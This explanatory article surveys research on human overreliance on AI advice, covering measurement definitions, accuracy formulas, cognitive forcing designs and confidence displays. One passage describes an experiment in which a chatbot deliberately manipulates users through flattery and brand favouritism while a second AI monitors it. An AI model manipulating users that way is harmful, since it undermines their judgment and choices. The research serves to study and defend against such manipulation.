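# Interface designs that strengthen user judgment rather than replace it

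## Overreliance on AI advice and how it is measured

Overreliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. It can happen with the many AI products that give advice and leave the decision to a person, such as a chatbot that answers a question or a diagnostic program that flags a shadow on a scan. Most of these products show their answer at once. To address overreliance, some have interfaces that make the user do part of the thinking, in the hope that the user will catch the AI's mistakes and stay able to catch them.

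In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured overreliance with puzzles of the kind used in the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The researchers gave seven such puzzles to 359 people. Those who worked alone got 45.8% right. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the intuitive wrong one on others. When the chatbot was wrong, this group got only 31.5% right, even though many of them never opened the chat. Those who did open it followed the wrong answer 79.8% of the time. So some people who would have solved a puzzle alone got it wrong because they followed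 the chatbot. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% against 65% for those who worked alone.

Overreliance is usually measured as the share of wrong advice that users accept, here 79.8%. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, which the same people did 7.3% of the time. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Complementary performance means that a person with AI gets better results than either would alone. It is the usual argument for keeping a person in the decision, but it is rare. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) looked at earlier experiments and found that people with AI typically do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

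### Why people accept advice without checking it

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people avoid the effort of checking each piece of AI advice and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, which they apply to all its advice. Users may even take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without examining what it says.

This argument draws on the two-process account of thinking, which divides thought into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). Fast thinking handles most daily decisions well enough, so people seldom use the slow kind, and a fluent answer on the screen gives them little reason to. The account has critics, and Shaw and Nave, who build on it, concede that it is simplistic.

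Their own data only partly fit this explanation. In one experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. So when people make the effort, they can tell good advice from bad somewhat better than they usually do. However, the feedback also revealed that the chatbot made mistakes, so motivation may not explain all of the improvement, and these participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A 30-second time limit, which should prevent slow thinking, also made little difference. People followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

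### What counts as overreliance

Researchers disagree on what counts as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. Ten studies count every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, which the review calls the traditional view. Another ten look only at cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed, because a user who had already made the same mistake did not rely on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this narrower definition, counting cases where the user starts out right and switches to the AI's wrong answer. The remaining two studies in the review measure whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse.

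The measured rate of overreliance depends heavily on whether a study counts every case in which a user ends up agreeing with wrong advice, or only those in which the user switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose a woman answers 100 yes-or-no questions and then sees the AI's answers, 20 of which are wrong. She had already made the same mistake on 8 of those 20, and she keeps her answers. She was right on the other 12 but switches on 3. Her overreliance rate is 55% (11 of 20) by the first measure and 25% (3 of 12) by the second.

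- On the traditional view she accepted 11 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, or 55%.
- *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only the cases where she disagreed with wrong advice, which gives 3 of 12, or 25%.
- The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis divides the 3 switches by all her disagreements with the AI, including those where the AI was right. If there were 18 of those, the figure is 3 of 30, or 10%.

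Overreliance rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help and counted overreliance only when a team gave up a right answer for wrong advice. By that measure, overreliance rose to just above 10% when several AIs agreed on the same wrong answer, far below the 79.8% in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. The teams may well have been more careful, but Shaw and Nave did not record first answers, so their figure includes people who would have given the tempting wrong answer without the advice. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% correct in their experiment is a better guide to the harm the wrong advice did.

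The narrower definition requires people to give a first answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review collect one. But asking for a first answer is also a standard way to reduce overreliance, so the measurement changes the behaviour it is meant to record. *Beyond AI advice* describes an alternative for studies with a control group. For each case, the researchers find the share of unassisted people who disagreed with the AI, then check how much of that disagreement disappears among people who saw the advice. This gives a rate for the group but not for any individual.

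### From reliance to accuracy

Reliance rates don't yet say whether the decisions were any good. A little bookkeeping connects the two. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r₊* the share of right advice that users accept, and *r₋* the share of wrong advice that they accept. Let *h* be the chance that a user finds the right answer after rejecting wrong advice. The accuracy of the person with the AI is then

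A = a·r₊ + (1−a)(1−r₋)·h

The term *a·r₊* covers questions where the AI was right and the user accepted its answer. The rest of the formula covers questions where the AI was wrong and the user rejected its answer and then found the right one. The formula assumes that each question has exactly one right answer, so a user who rejects right advice is always wrong. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice leaves only the right answer, so *h* is 1. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out this two-option case in detail.

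In a hypothetical example, an AI is right 80% of the time, and its users accept 90% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. Users who reject right advice answer incorrectly, while those who reject wrong advice find the right answer half the time. Their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.76, compared with 0.80 for the AI alone.

Now suppose a new interface cuts the acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40%. If users still accept 90% of right advice, accuracy rises to 0.78. But users who have grown more suspicious may reject some good advice too. If their acceptance of right advice drops to 85%, accuracy falls to 0.74, which is lower than before the redesign even though overreliance fell by a third.

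| | Right advice accepted (r₊) | Wrong advice accepted (r₋) | Accuracy (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interface | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Less overreliance | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Less overreliance, more underreliance | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

With these numbers, a design has to reduce overreliance by eight percentage points to offset each point of underreliance it adds, and this ratio rises as the model gets better. Being more accurate than the AI alone is even harder. Users who accept 90% of right advice would have to reject more than 80% of wrong advice. Users who accept 85% of right advice would be less accurate than the AI even if they rejected all wrong advice.

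The quantity *h*, which is how often people answer correctly after rejecting wrong advice, deserves more attention than it gets. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and got the puzzle right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. That puts *h* at about 0.74. It rises to 0.88 with payment and feedback and drops to 0.31 under the time limit, partly because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

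Where *h* is low, overreliance may reduce accuracy very little, because people would have got few of those questions right on their own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) included 76 questions that the AI got wrong, and unassisted people got only 19.3% of those right. Seeing the model's top two answers led participants to adopt wrong ones more often than not, but their accuracy was 24.6%, not significantly different from working alone.

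An interface can also raise accuracy while making overreliance worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that drew on several kinds of input and was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall recommendation, while others also saw a separate recommendation for each kind of input, with explanations. Those who saw the separate recommendations accepted right advice more often (77.4% vs. 67.8%), but they also accepted wrong advice more often (64.6% vs. 56.2%). Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, their accuracy was still higher (66.9% vs. 61.8%), though accepting all the advice would have given 75%. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong, so measuring accuracy alone would make the fuller interface look more successful than it was.

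That ability to tell right advice from wrong is called discrimination, and neither accuracy nor overreliance measures it alone. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the two measures can differ widely. If an AI gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 70 are right, one user might accept only 30, all of them right, and reject the rest, while another accepts 90, including all 30 wrong ones. Both make 60 correct decisions, but the first has an overreliance rate of zero and the second a rate of 100%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates two sources of loss, following the AI too often or too seldom and failing to tell one case from another, and measures both against what a perfectly rational decision-maker would achieve.

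Small experiments can mislead because a person can outperform an AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if 7 of an AI's 10 recommendations are correct, a person who accepts 7 at random and rejects the other 3 has an 18.3% chance of being more accurate than the AI.

### Questions without one right answer

Overreliance is harder to measure in tasks such as summarising or travel planning, where a chatbot's answer can be partly right and the user can accept only part of it. To address this, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot whose replies contained plausible, deliberately planted errors. They then counted how many of these errors remained in the finished work. The researchers also logged clicks and keystrokes.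 Heavy overreliers tended to skip the task description and paste whole passages. Some of them hesitated over a false claim, asked the chatbot a follow-up question, and accepted the claim anyway. A score based only on the final text would miss that hesitation, which is probably the moment when an interface could have helped.

The formula also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, with or without a chatbot that was nearly always wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without the chatbot and 6% with it. In a later experiment, access to the chatbot cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average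 confidence from about 30 to 76. A doctor who admits to not knowing can order another test, so a measure that scores "I don't know" the same as a confident mistake understates the harm done by bad advice.

### Accuracy, skill and trust

Studies of AI advice often mix up three outcomes: how accurate people are while using the AI, how skilled they are without it afterward, and how much they say they trust it. Accuracy with the AI is the easiest to measure, and 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review report it. To measure skill, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again, which Raees and Papangelis found they rarely do. People using a tool that gives them correct answers can score perfectly on accuracy without learning anything. Their skills may even decline. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors performed worse without AI after repeatedly deferring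 to it.

Trust is an attitude that people report on questionnaires. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, someone short of time may follow a tool they distrust. In the puzzle experiment, though, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Users' ratings are also an unreliable guide to good design. In a nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the worst ratings to the interfaces that reduced overreliance the most.

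Designers have tried four main ways to get users to exercise their own judgment. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt quick acceptance of the AI's answer at the moment of decision, for instance by having users give their own answer first. Displays of uncertainty and sources show how likely an answer is to be wrong, or link its claims to evidence users can check. Reasoning displays show the steps behind an answer, or the arguments for and against it, so that users can look for flaws. Socratic modes withhold the answer and use questions and hints to lead users to it.

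## Interfaces that make users think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine. Doctors who misdiagnose a patient often have the knowledge they need, but bias misleads them or they put the facts together badly. Hospitals can teach doctors about common errors of judgment in advance, or they can build a safeguard into the decision itself. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry wrote about such safeguards in 2003, calling them cognitive forcing strategies. Examples include a checklist and a diagnostic time-out, in which the doctor deliberately pauses before committing to a diagnosis. A hospital may also require doctors to rule out an alternative, so that a doctor who has attributed chest pain to heartburn has to consider a heart attack before sending the patient home.

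Buçinca and colleagues, who adapted forcing functions for AI tools in 2021, cite studies in which these safeguards improved diagnosis more than teaching did. With an AI tool, however, the answer a doctor might accept too quickly comes from the tool rather than from their own thinking. A forcing function therefore has to delay the AI's answer or give the user something to do before accepting it.

### Three ways to hold back the answer

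In the 2021 experiment, people looked at photographs of meals and tried to reduce the carbohydrates in each one. They chose one of about ten listed ingredients to remove, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from a second list. Someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient about 10% of the time and the right pair about 1% of the time.

The AI was a simulation that gave correct advice 75% of the time, which let the researchers control how often and in what way it failed. It listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognised and suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates. Each replacement came with an explanation that gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and the similarity in flavour. When the AI was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something already low in them. A user could catch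 the mistake by checking the photograph and noticing an ingredient the AI had left out, such as rice.

The researchers built three forcing designs around this AI:

- With advice on request, the suggestion stayed hidden until the user clicked a button. The researchers expected people to engage more with advice they had asked for. Earlier work had also found that unsolicited advice can provoke people into resisting it.
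- With the user's own answer first, participants completed the task unaided, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever answer one sees first. The researchers also thought that people would be curious about why the AI disagreed with them.
- With the 30-second wait, participants read a message that the AI was processing the image, and only then saw its suggestion. The simulated AI had nothing to process. The delay gave people time to form a guess, which they could check against the explanation.

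None of these designs makes users consider why the AI might be wrong, although one paper describes its experiment as doing so. That paper, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), tests forcing functions on an AI's plan for a writing task.

For comparison, two plain interfaces showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain. Another condition had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. Each person used two different interfaces and answered 12 scored questions with each. Three of every 12 questions came with wrong advice.

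### What forcing gained and what it cost

The table shows how often people found the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. It pools the two plain interfaces into one group and the three forcing designs into another, because there were no significant differences within either group. The last row is calculated from the other figures.

| | No AI | Plain interfaces | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
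| Right choice when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the advice was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

On questions where the AI was wrong, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people who saw its advice at once found it only 8% of the time. Making people think before they accepted the advice raised this to 27%, which recovers a little less than half of the loss.

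Yet accuracy over all questions barely changed, rising from 56% to 57%. Since people did much better when the advice was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. A quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, and people using the plain interfaces answered 8% of those correctly. To reach 56% overall, they must have answered about 72% of the other questions correctly. The same calculation gives about 67% for the forcing designs. So forcing seems to have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on the questions where the AI was right, and there were three times as many of those.

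Finding the right ingredient on these questions meant agreeing with the AI, so the five-point loss is a rise in underreliance. When advice was available only on request, some of these people may never have seen it. The estimate is rough because it comes from rounded averages with standard errors of two or three points, and the true loss could be close to zero.

If the loss is real, it matters more as models get better. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would find the right ingredient on about 66% of questions with the plain interfaces and 63% with forcing. Under the same assumption, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. People might well treat a better AI differently, but designers can't assume that adding a forcing step to a very accurate model will improve decisions.

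With forcing, people seem to have kept using the AI's advice when it was good. If they had simply ignored the AI more often, their results should look like a blend of the no-AI and plain-interface columns. Raising their accuracy from 8% to 27% when the advice was wrong would then have meant answering just under half the questions as if they had no AI, and their accuracy over all questions would have been about 50%. It was 57%. Forcing also helped people choose better after rejecting wrong advice. About half of them then found the right ingredient, compared with fewer than a quarter with the plain interfaces.

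The gains were smaller on the full task, where people also had to choose the best replacement. When the advice was wrong, people got 3% of answers right with the plain interfaces, 9% with forcing and 18% with no AI. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change. Over all questions, people got 35% right with the plain interfaces and 33% with forcing. They could have got 75% right by accepting every suggestion.

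### Why people may not want it

Correlations across participants are the main evidence for the finding that people gave the worst ratings to the interfaces that reduced overreliance the most. Participants who did well when the AI's advice was wrong tended to trust and like the interface less, but the average ratings differed little between designs. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.78 for the plain interfaces and 3.62 for the forcing designs, and their trust at 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was statistically significant. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but no more difficult to work with, and they preferred them to having no AI.

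The correlation with trust may also exist because people who catch an AI making mistakes have good reason to trust it less, whatever the interface looks like.

### Who benefits

Some people enjoy mental effort more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questionnaire items and split participants at the median into high and low scorers. They worried that forcing would mainly help people who already like to think, and so widen the gap between the two groups.

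When the advice was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient. High scorers went from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%, gains that were similar and statistically significant. On the full task, which was harder, high scorers gained more, going from 2% to 11%, while low scorers went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

With the plain interfaces, high scorers accepted the AI's wrong ingredient more often than low scorers did (77% of the time, compared with 50%). Low scorers still did no better, because they more often picked an ingredient that was neither the AI's choice nor the right one (38% of the time, compared with 16% for high scorers).

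High scorers gained the most from forcing, but their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Low scorers' ratings did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people less inclined to think hard might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it.

Showing AI advice only on request seems a poor way to make users think before they accept an answer. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) asked 142 people to choose between sets of exercises for fictional characters, and on some questions hid the AI's advice behind a button. High scorers clicked the button 52% of the time and low scorers only 21%. Most low scorers therefore worked almost as if they had no AI, which protected them from bad advice but also deprived them of good advice.

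In *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), 810 people sorted statements about food into facts and myths for an imagined pamphlet on children's health, and could ask ChatGPT for its decisions and explanations. How they used ChatGPT varied with how they usually made decisions. An interface that helps only when asked will therefore help some people more than others, and not necessarily those who need it most.

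### Does the interruption do all the work?

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman has a more basic doubt about forcing experiments. In a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, she writes that she feels disappointed when she reads that a forcing function improved people's decisions, whether about AI advice, misinformation or computer security. If a brief interruption is enough, she argues, people were not thinking much before it, and researchers were wrong to treat their choices as deliberate. The result can also hide differences in why people are thoughtless and how they react to being stopped. She expects the harder problems to be those where people do reason deliberately but are steered by certain beliefs or intuitions.

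Hullman concedes that her reaction is partly unfair, since the problems are important and an interruption may work better than most alternatives. In the comments under the post, she proposes using the effect of forcing as a baseline estimate of how much people gain from paying attention. Any more elaborate design, such as a new kind of explanation, should have to improve on it.

The meal experiment provides only part of such a baseline. Every forcing design included an explanation, so the effect of the interruption alone is unknown. However, the 30-second design required users only to wait, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the more demanding designs. This is consistent with Hullman's suspicion that the pause itself produces most of the benefit, though a study of this size could easily have missed a modest difference.

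The best reply to her post is that simple interruptions are not always easy. A commenter recalls pulling into the parking lot at work and realising that they had driven the whole 45 minutes on autopilot. People go through the day without interrupting themselves, even when they know they should. If so, an interface that interrupts them at the right moment is useful even if the psychology behind it is unsurprising, because they would not have stopped on their own. Another commenter adds that people who stop to think may still decide badly.

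Hullman also worries that these results seem to limit what any cleverer design could achieve, but two experiments with partial explanations suggest that designs can do better. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tried to make people think by leaving gaps in the AI's explanation for them to fill. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. In these tasks, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more.

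This seems to contradict the meal experiment, where people saw explanations and still accepted most of the wrong advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a way to reconcile the two. It proposes that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit, and it treats forcing functions as one way to change that effort. On this view, a good explanation makes mistakes easy to find. Adding up the distances along a suggested path is probably easier than working out which food is missing from a list.

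The difficulty of the task matters for the same reason. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people decisions that ranged from easy to very hard. Explanations reduced overreliance when the decisions were easy, but the benefit disappeared as they got harder, and explanations may have increased overreliance on the hardest ones. Forcing users to think first probably has a similar limit, because a short delay is of little use to someone who couldn't find the answer with much more time.

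### Forcing in conversations with chatbots

In most forcing experiments, the user makes a series of separate decisions, each with one piece of advice. A chatbot, however, can give advice over many turns and argue for it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 150 people, tested forcing in this setting. Participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at set points, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. A second AI monitored the conversation for manipulation.

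One group saw a warning when the monitor detected something. Another saw the same warning and had to write a reply, which was the forcing step. Two more groups were briefed about manipulation beforehand, and one of them also did a writing exercise. A control group received no help. The control group followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. The plain warning cut this to 53.7%. Neither the warning with a required reply nor the briefings had a detectable benefit over no help.

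The researchers suggest two reasons why a written reply would cancel out a useful warning, though they tested neither. Writing may use up the attention people need to examine the chatbot's message, or people who have to justify a choice may talk themselves into it. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a small or moderate benefit from forcing. The choices also had no real consequences, since nobody had to stay in the hotel they picked. A manipulative message came before every decision, so the experiment can't measure underreliance, and warnings that put people off good advice as well as bad would have looked just as successful.

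Other results have been disappointing too. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on decisions about mental health emergencies, in which forcing failed to counteract a biased AI. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 review of the roles people assign to language models in decision-making, notes that forcing has sometimes made people more inclined to follow the AI. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. Most forcing experiments last only one sitting (the meal experiment took 15 minutes on average), which is too short for this kind of fatigue to show.

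A gentler design asks for the user's reasoning and has the AI build on it, much as some AI tutors require an attempt before they help. *AI Help Me Think but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of AI with one that made recommendations, in a study of investment decisions. The AI that built on people's own reasoning fitted better into their thinking and led to slightly better outcomes. The recommending AI took less effort to use and gave people more ideas they hadn't had. A person who starts from their own reasoning may be less likely to follow a bad suggestion, but may also miss a good one that lies outside it.

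### Deciding when to interrupt

If forcing helps when the advice is wrong and hurts when it is right, the obvious improvement is to use it only when the advice is likely to be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues proposed this in 2021, and the 2026 exercise study tested a version of it. The researchers applied reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions bring the best results, to the records of the 142 people who had chosen exercises. For each question, the software selected one of four kinds of support: no help, advice on request, an explanation without a recommendation, or a recommendation with an explanation. It took into account the AI's uncertainty, how much the person seemed to know and their score on need for cognition.

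The researchers then tested the software with 316 new participants in one experiment and 964 in another. In both, people made more accurate decisions with support chosen for accuracy than with an AI that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. Some groups did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In the smaller experiment, high scorers on need for cognition got 75% right, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI alone. In the larger one, low scorers got 77% right, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

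The software reduced overreliance mainly by showing people less wrong advice, rather than by making them think. It tended to show the recommendation when the AI was right, and when the AI was wrong it usually offered no help or gave low scorers a button they seldom clicked. A product that copies this approach needs a good signal of when its model is likely to be wrong, which is easier to arrange with a simulated AI than with a real one.

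The larger experiment also casts doubt on the theory behind forcing, that people accept bad advice because they don't engage with it. Low scorers who always received an explanation without a recommendation had to reach the answer themselves. They learned more about choosing exercises than those who always received both, which suggests they were thinking harder, but they also overrelied on the AI more. When the AI was wrong, its explanations were true but irrelevant to the case, so people could study them carefully, learn something and still make the wrong choice.

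## Displays of uncertainty and sources

A product that interrupts users only when the advice is likely to be wrong has to estimate how likely that is. Some products show users this estimate and let them decide what to check. The estimate may appear as a percentage, a label such as "low confidence", a highlighted passage or a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". Other products link their claims to sources, so users can check an answer even when the model gives no sign that it is wrong.

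### How a model estimates its confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers can use these probabilities as a measure of confidence, either word by word or averaged over an answer. This takes little extra computation, but the probabilities also drop when the same fact could be phrased in more than one way, and some companies don't make them available. Developers can instead ask the model the same question several times and check how often the answers agree in meaning, which takes more computation because the model has to generate each answer. They can also ask the model to rate its own confidence.

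Different ways of measuring an AI's confidence can give very different figures. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to find it among 24 similar ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time. Its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. When asked separately how likely each piece was to be right, it gave the piece it had placed an average of 55%.

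### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort *n* answers into *M* groups by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in group *m*, acc(Bₘ) is the share that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average stated confidence. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% on another 50, of which 30 are right. Accuracy and stated confidence differ by 0.10 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.05.

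A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence display doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. For that, the confidence scores need discrimination, meaning that they separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect AUROC is 1, and the model that always reports 80% would get 0.5, which is no better than a coin flip. A model can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. If it reports 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong, a user who noticed the pattern could catch every mistake.

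In the puzzle study, the researchers tried to repair the token probabilities with temperature scaling. This divides the model's score *s* for each piece by a constant *T* before turning the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/T)

A *T* above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which lowers the confidence the model displays. A *T* of 16.5 was chosen using the known right answers.

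| Confidence signal | Average confidence | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Token probabilities after scaling | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| The model's own statement | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Scaling removed most of the calibration error but did not improve discrimination, and the small differences in the last column could be due to chance. Even the best signal ranks a right placement above a wrong one only about two times in three. This is partly because the models handle lookalikes poorly. When the researchers filled the board with similar pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. A model tended to choose one with almost as much confidence as it would have had in the right piece, rather than spread its confidence across the lookalikes.

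Users can learn to correct for poor calibration. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a series of 50 AI judgments, each with a confidence score, asked whether the AI was right, and revealed the answer each time. The score was the only useful clue. When the AI was overconfident, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten, when they accepted 92% of its right ones. People adapted to an underconfident AI just as well. Many failed to adapt only when the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% never did much better than chance.

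The scores in this experiment were unusually informative, since someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Feedback can teach people to discount an overconfident model, but it can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones if the model is equally confident in both. Chatbot users also rarely find out immediately whether an answer was right.

Users also differ in discrimination, their ability to tell right advice from wrong. A simple measure is the share of right advice they accept minus the share of wrong advice they accept. A warning that lowers both shares equally doesn't widen that gap, even if it reduces overreliance.

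### What people think "confidence" means

A percentage is only useful if people know what it is a percentage of. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) first held hour-long interviews with eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. They showed participants mock-ups of a chatbot that answered a question about a drug's side effects and displayed its confidence in various ways.

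All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they interpreted confidence differently. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its work: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the same interview. Calibration concerns only the probability that the answer is right, so some users could see even a perfectly calibrated "85%" and conclude that they don't need to check.

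The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. In the previous 30 days, 81% had noticed at least one inaccurate answer. Nearly 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was. Still, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games.

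In one experiment, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. The wrong plant advice, for example, was to water the plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a figure of 85% or 30%, icons for sources, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording.

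These indicators had small effects. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was right, so a meaningless label affected ratings as much as correctness did. The interviewees had mostly preferred percentages to labels, but people in the experiment trusted percentages least, significantly less than plain labels and source icons.

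Warren and colleagues then told people whether the answer was right, and trust no longer differed between the indicators. This doesn't count heavily against the indicators, because a confidence label adds nothing once people know the truth. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The researchers also found that trust fell further when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence label, and they suggest that developers err on the side of caution.

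The experiment shows that people give some weight to a confidence label even when it is uninformative, which makes the label's reliability more important. It can't show whether confidence displays help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because its labels were unrelated to whether the answers were correct. It also measured impressions of a screenshot, and nobody had to act on the answer.

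Several interviewees wanted to know how the chatbot had arrived at its confidence figure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty were no more or less confident in their decisions than people who received none, and reported relying on the AI about as much. People in every group were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain. In the 2021 meal experiment, adding a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference either.

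### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A single uncertainty score for a long answer doesn't show that some parts may be more reliable than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested finer-grained displays with 192 people, nearly all of them graduates. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions after reading a chatbot's answer to each, which was right on four and wrong on four. Before deciding, they could open the links in the chatbot's answer or search Google.

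A control group saw no information about uncertainty. A second group saw one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, which the model had written itself. A third saw individual words shaded red according to their token probabilities. The last group saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. The gap in the table is the difference between the first two columns.

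| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |
| Claims and their relations | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |

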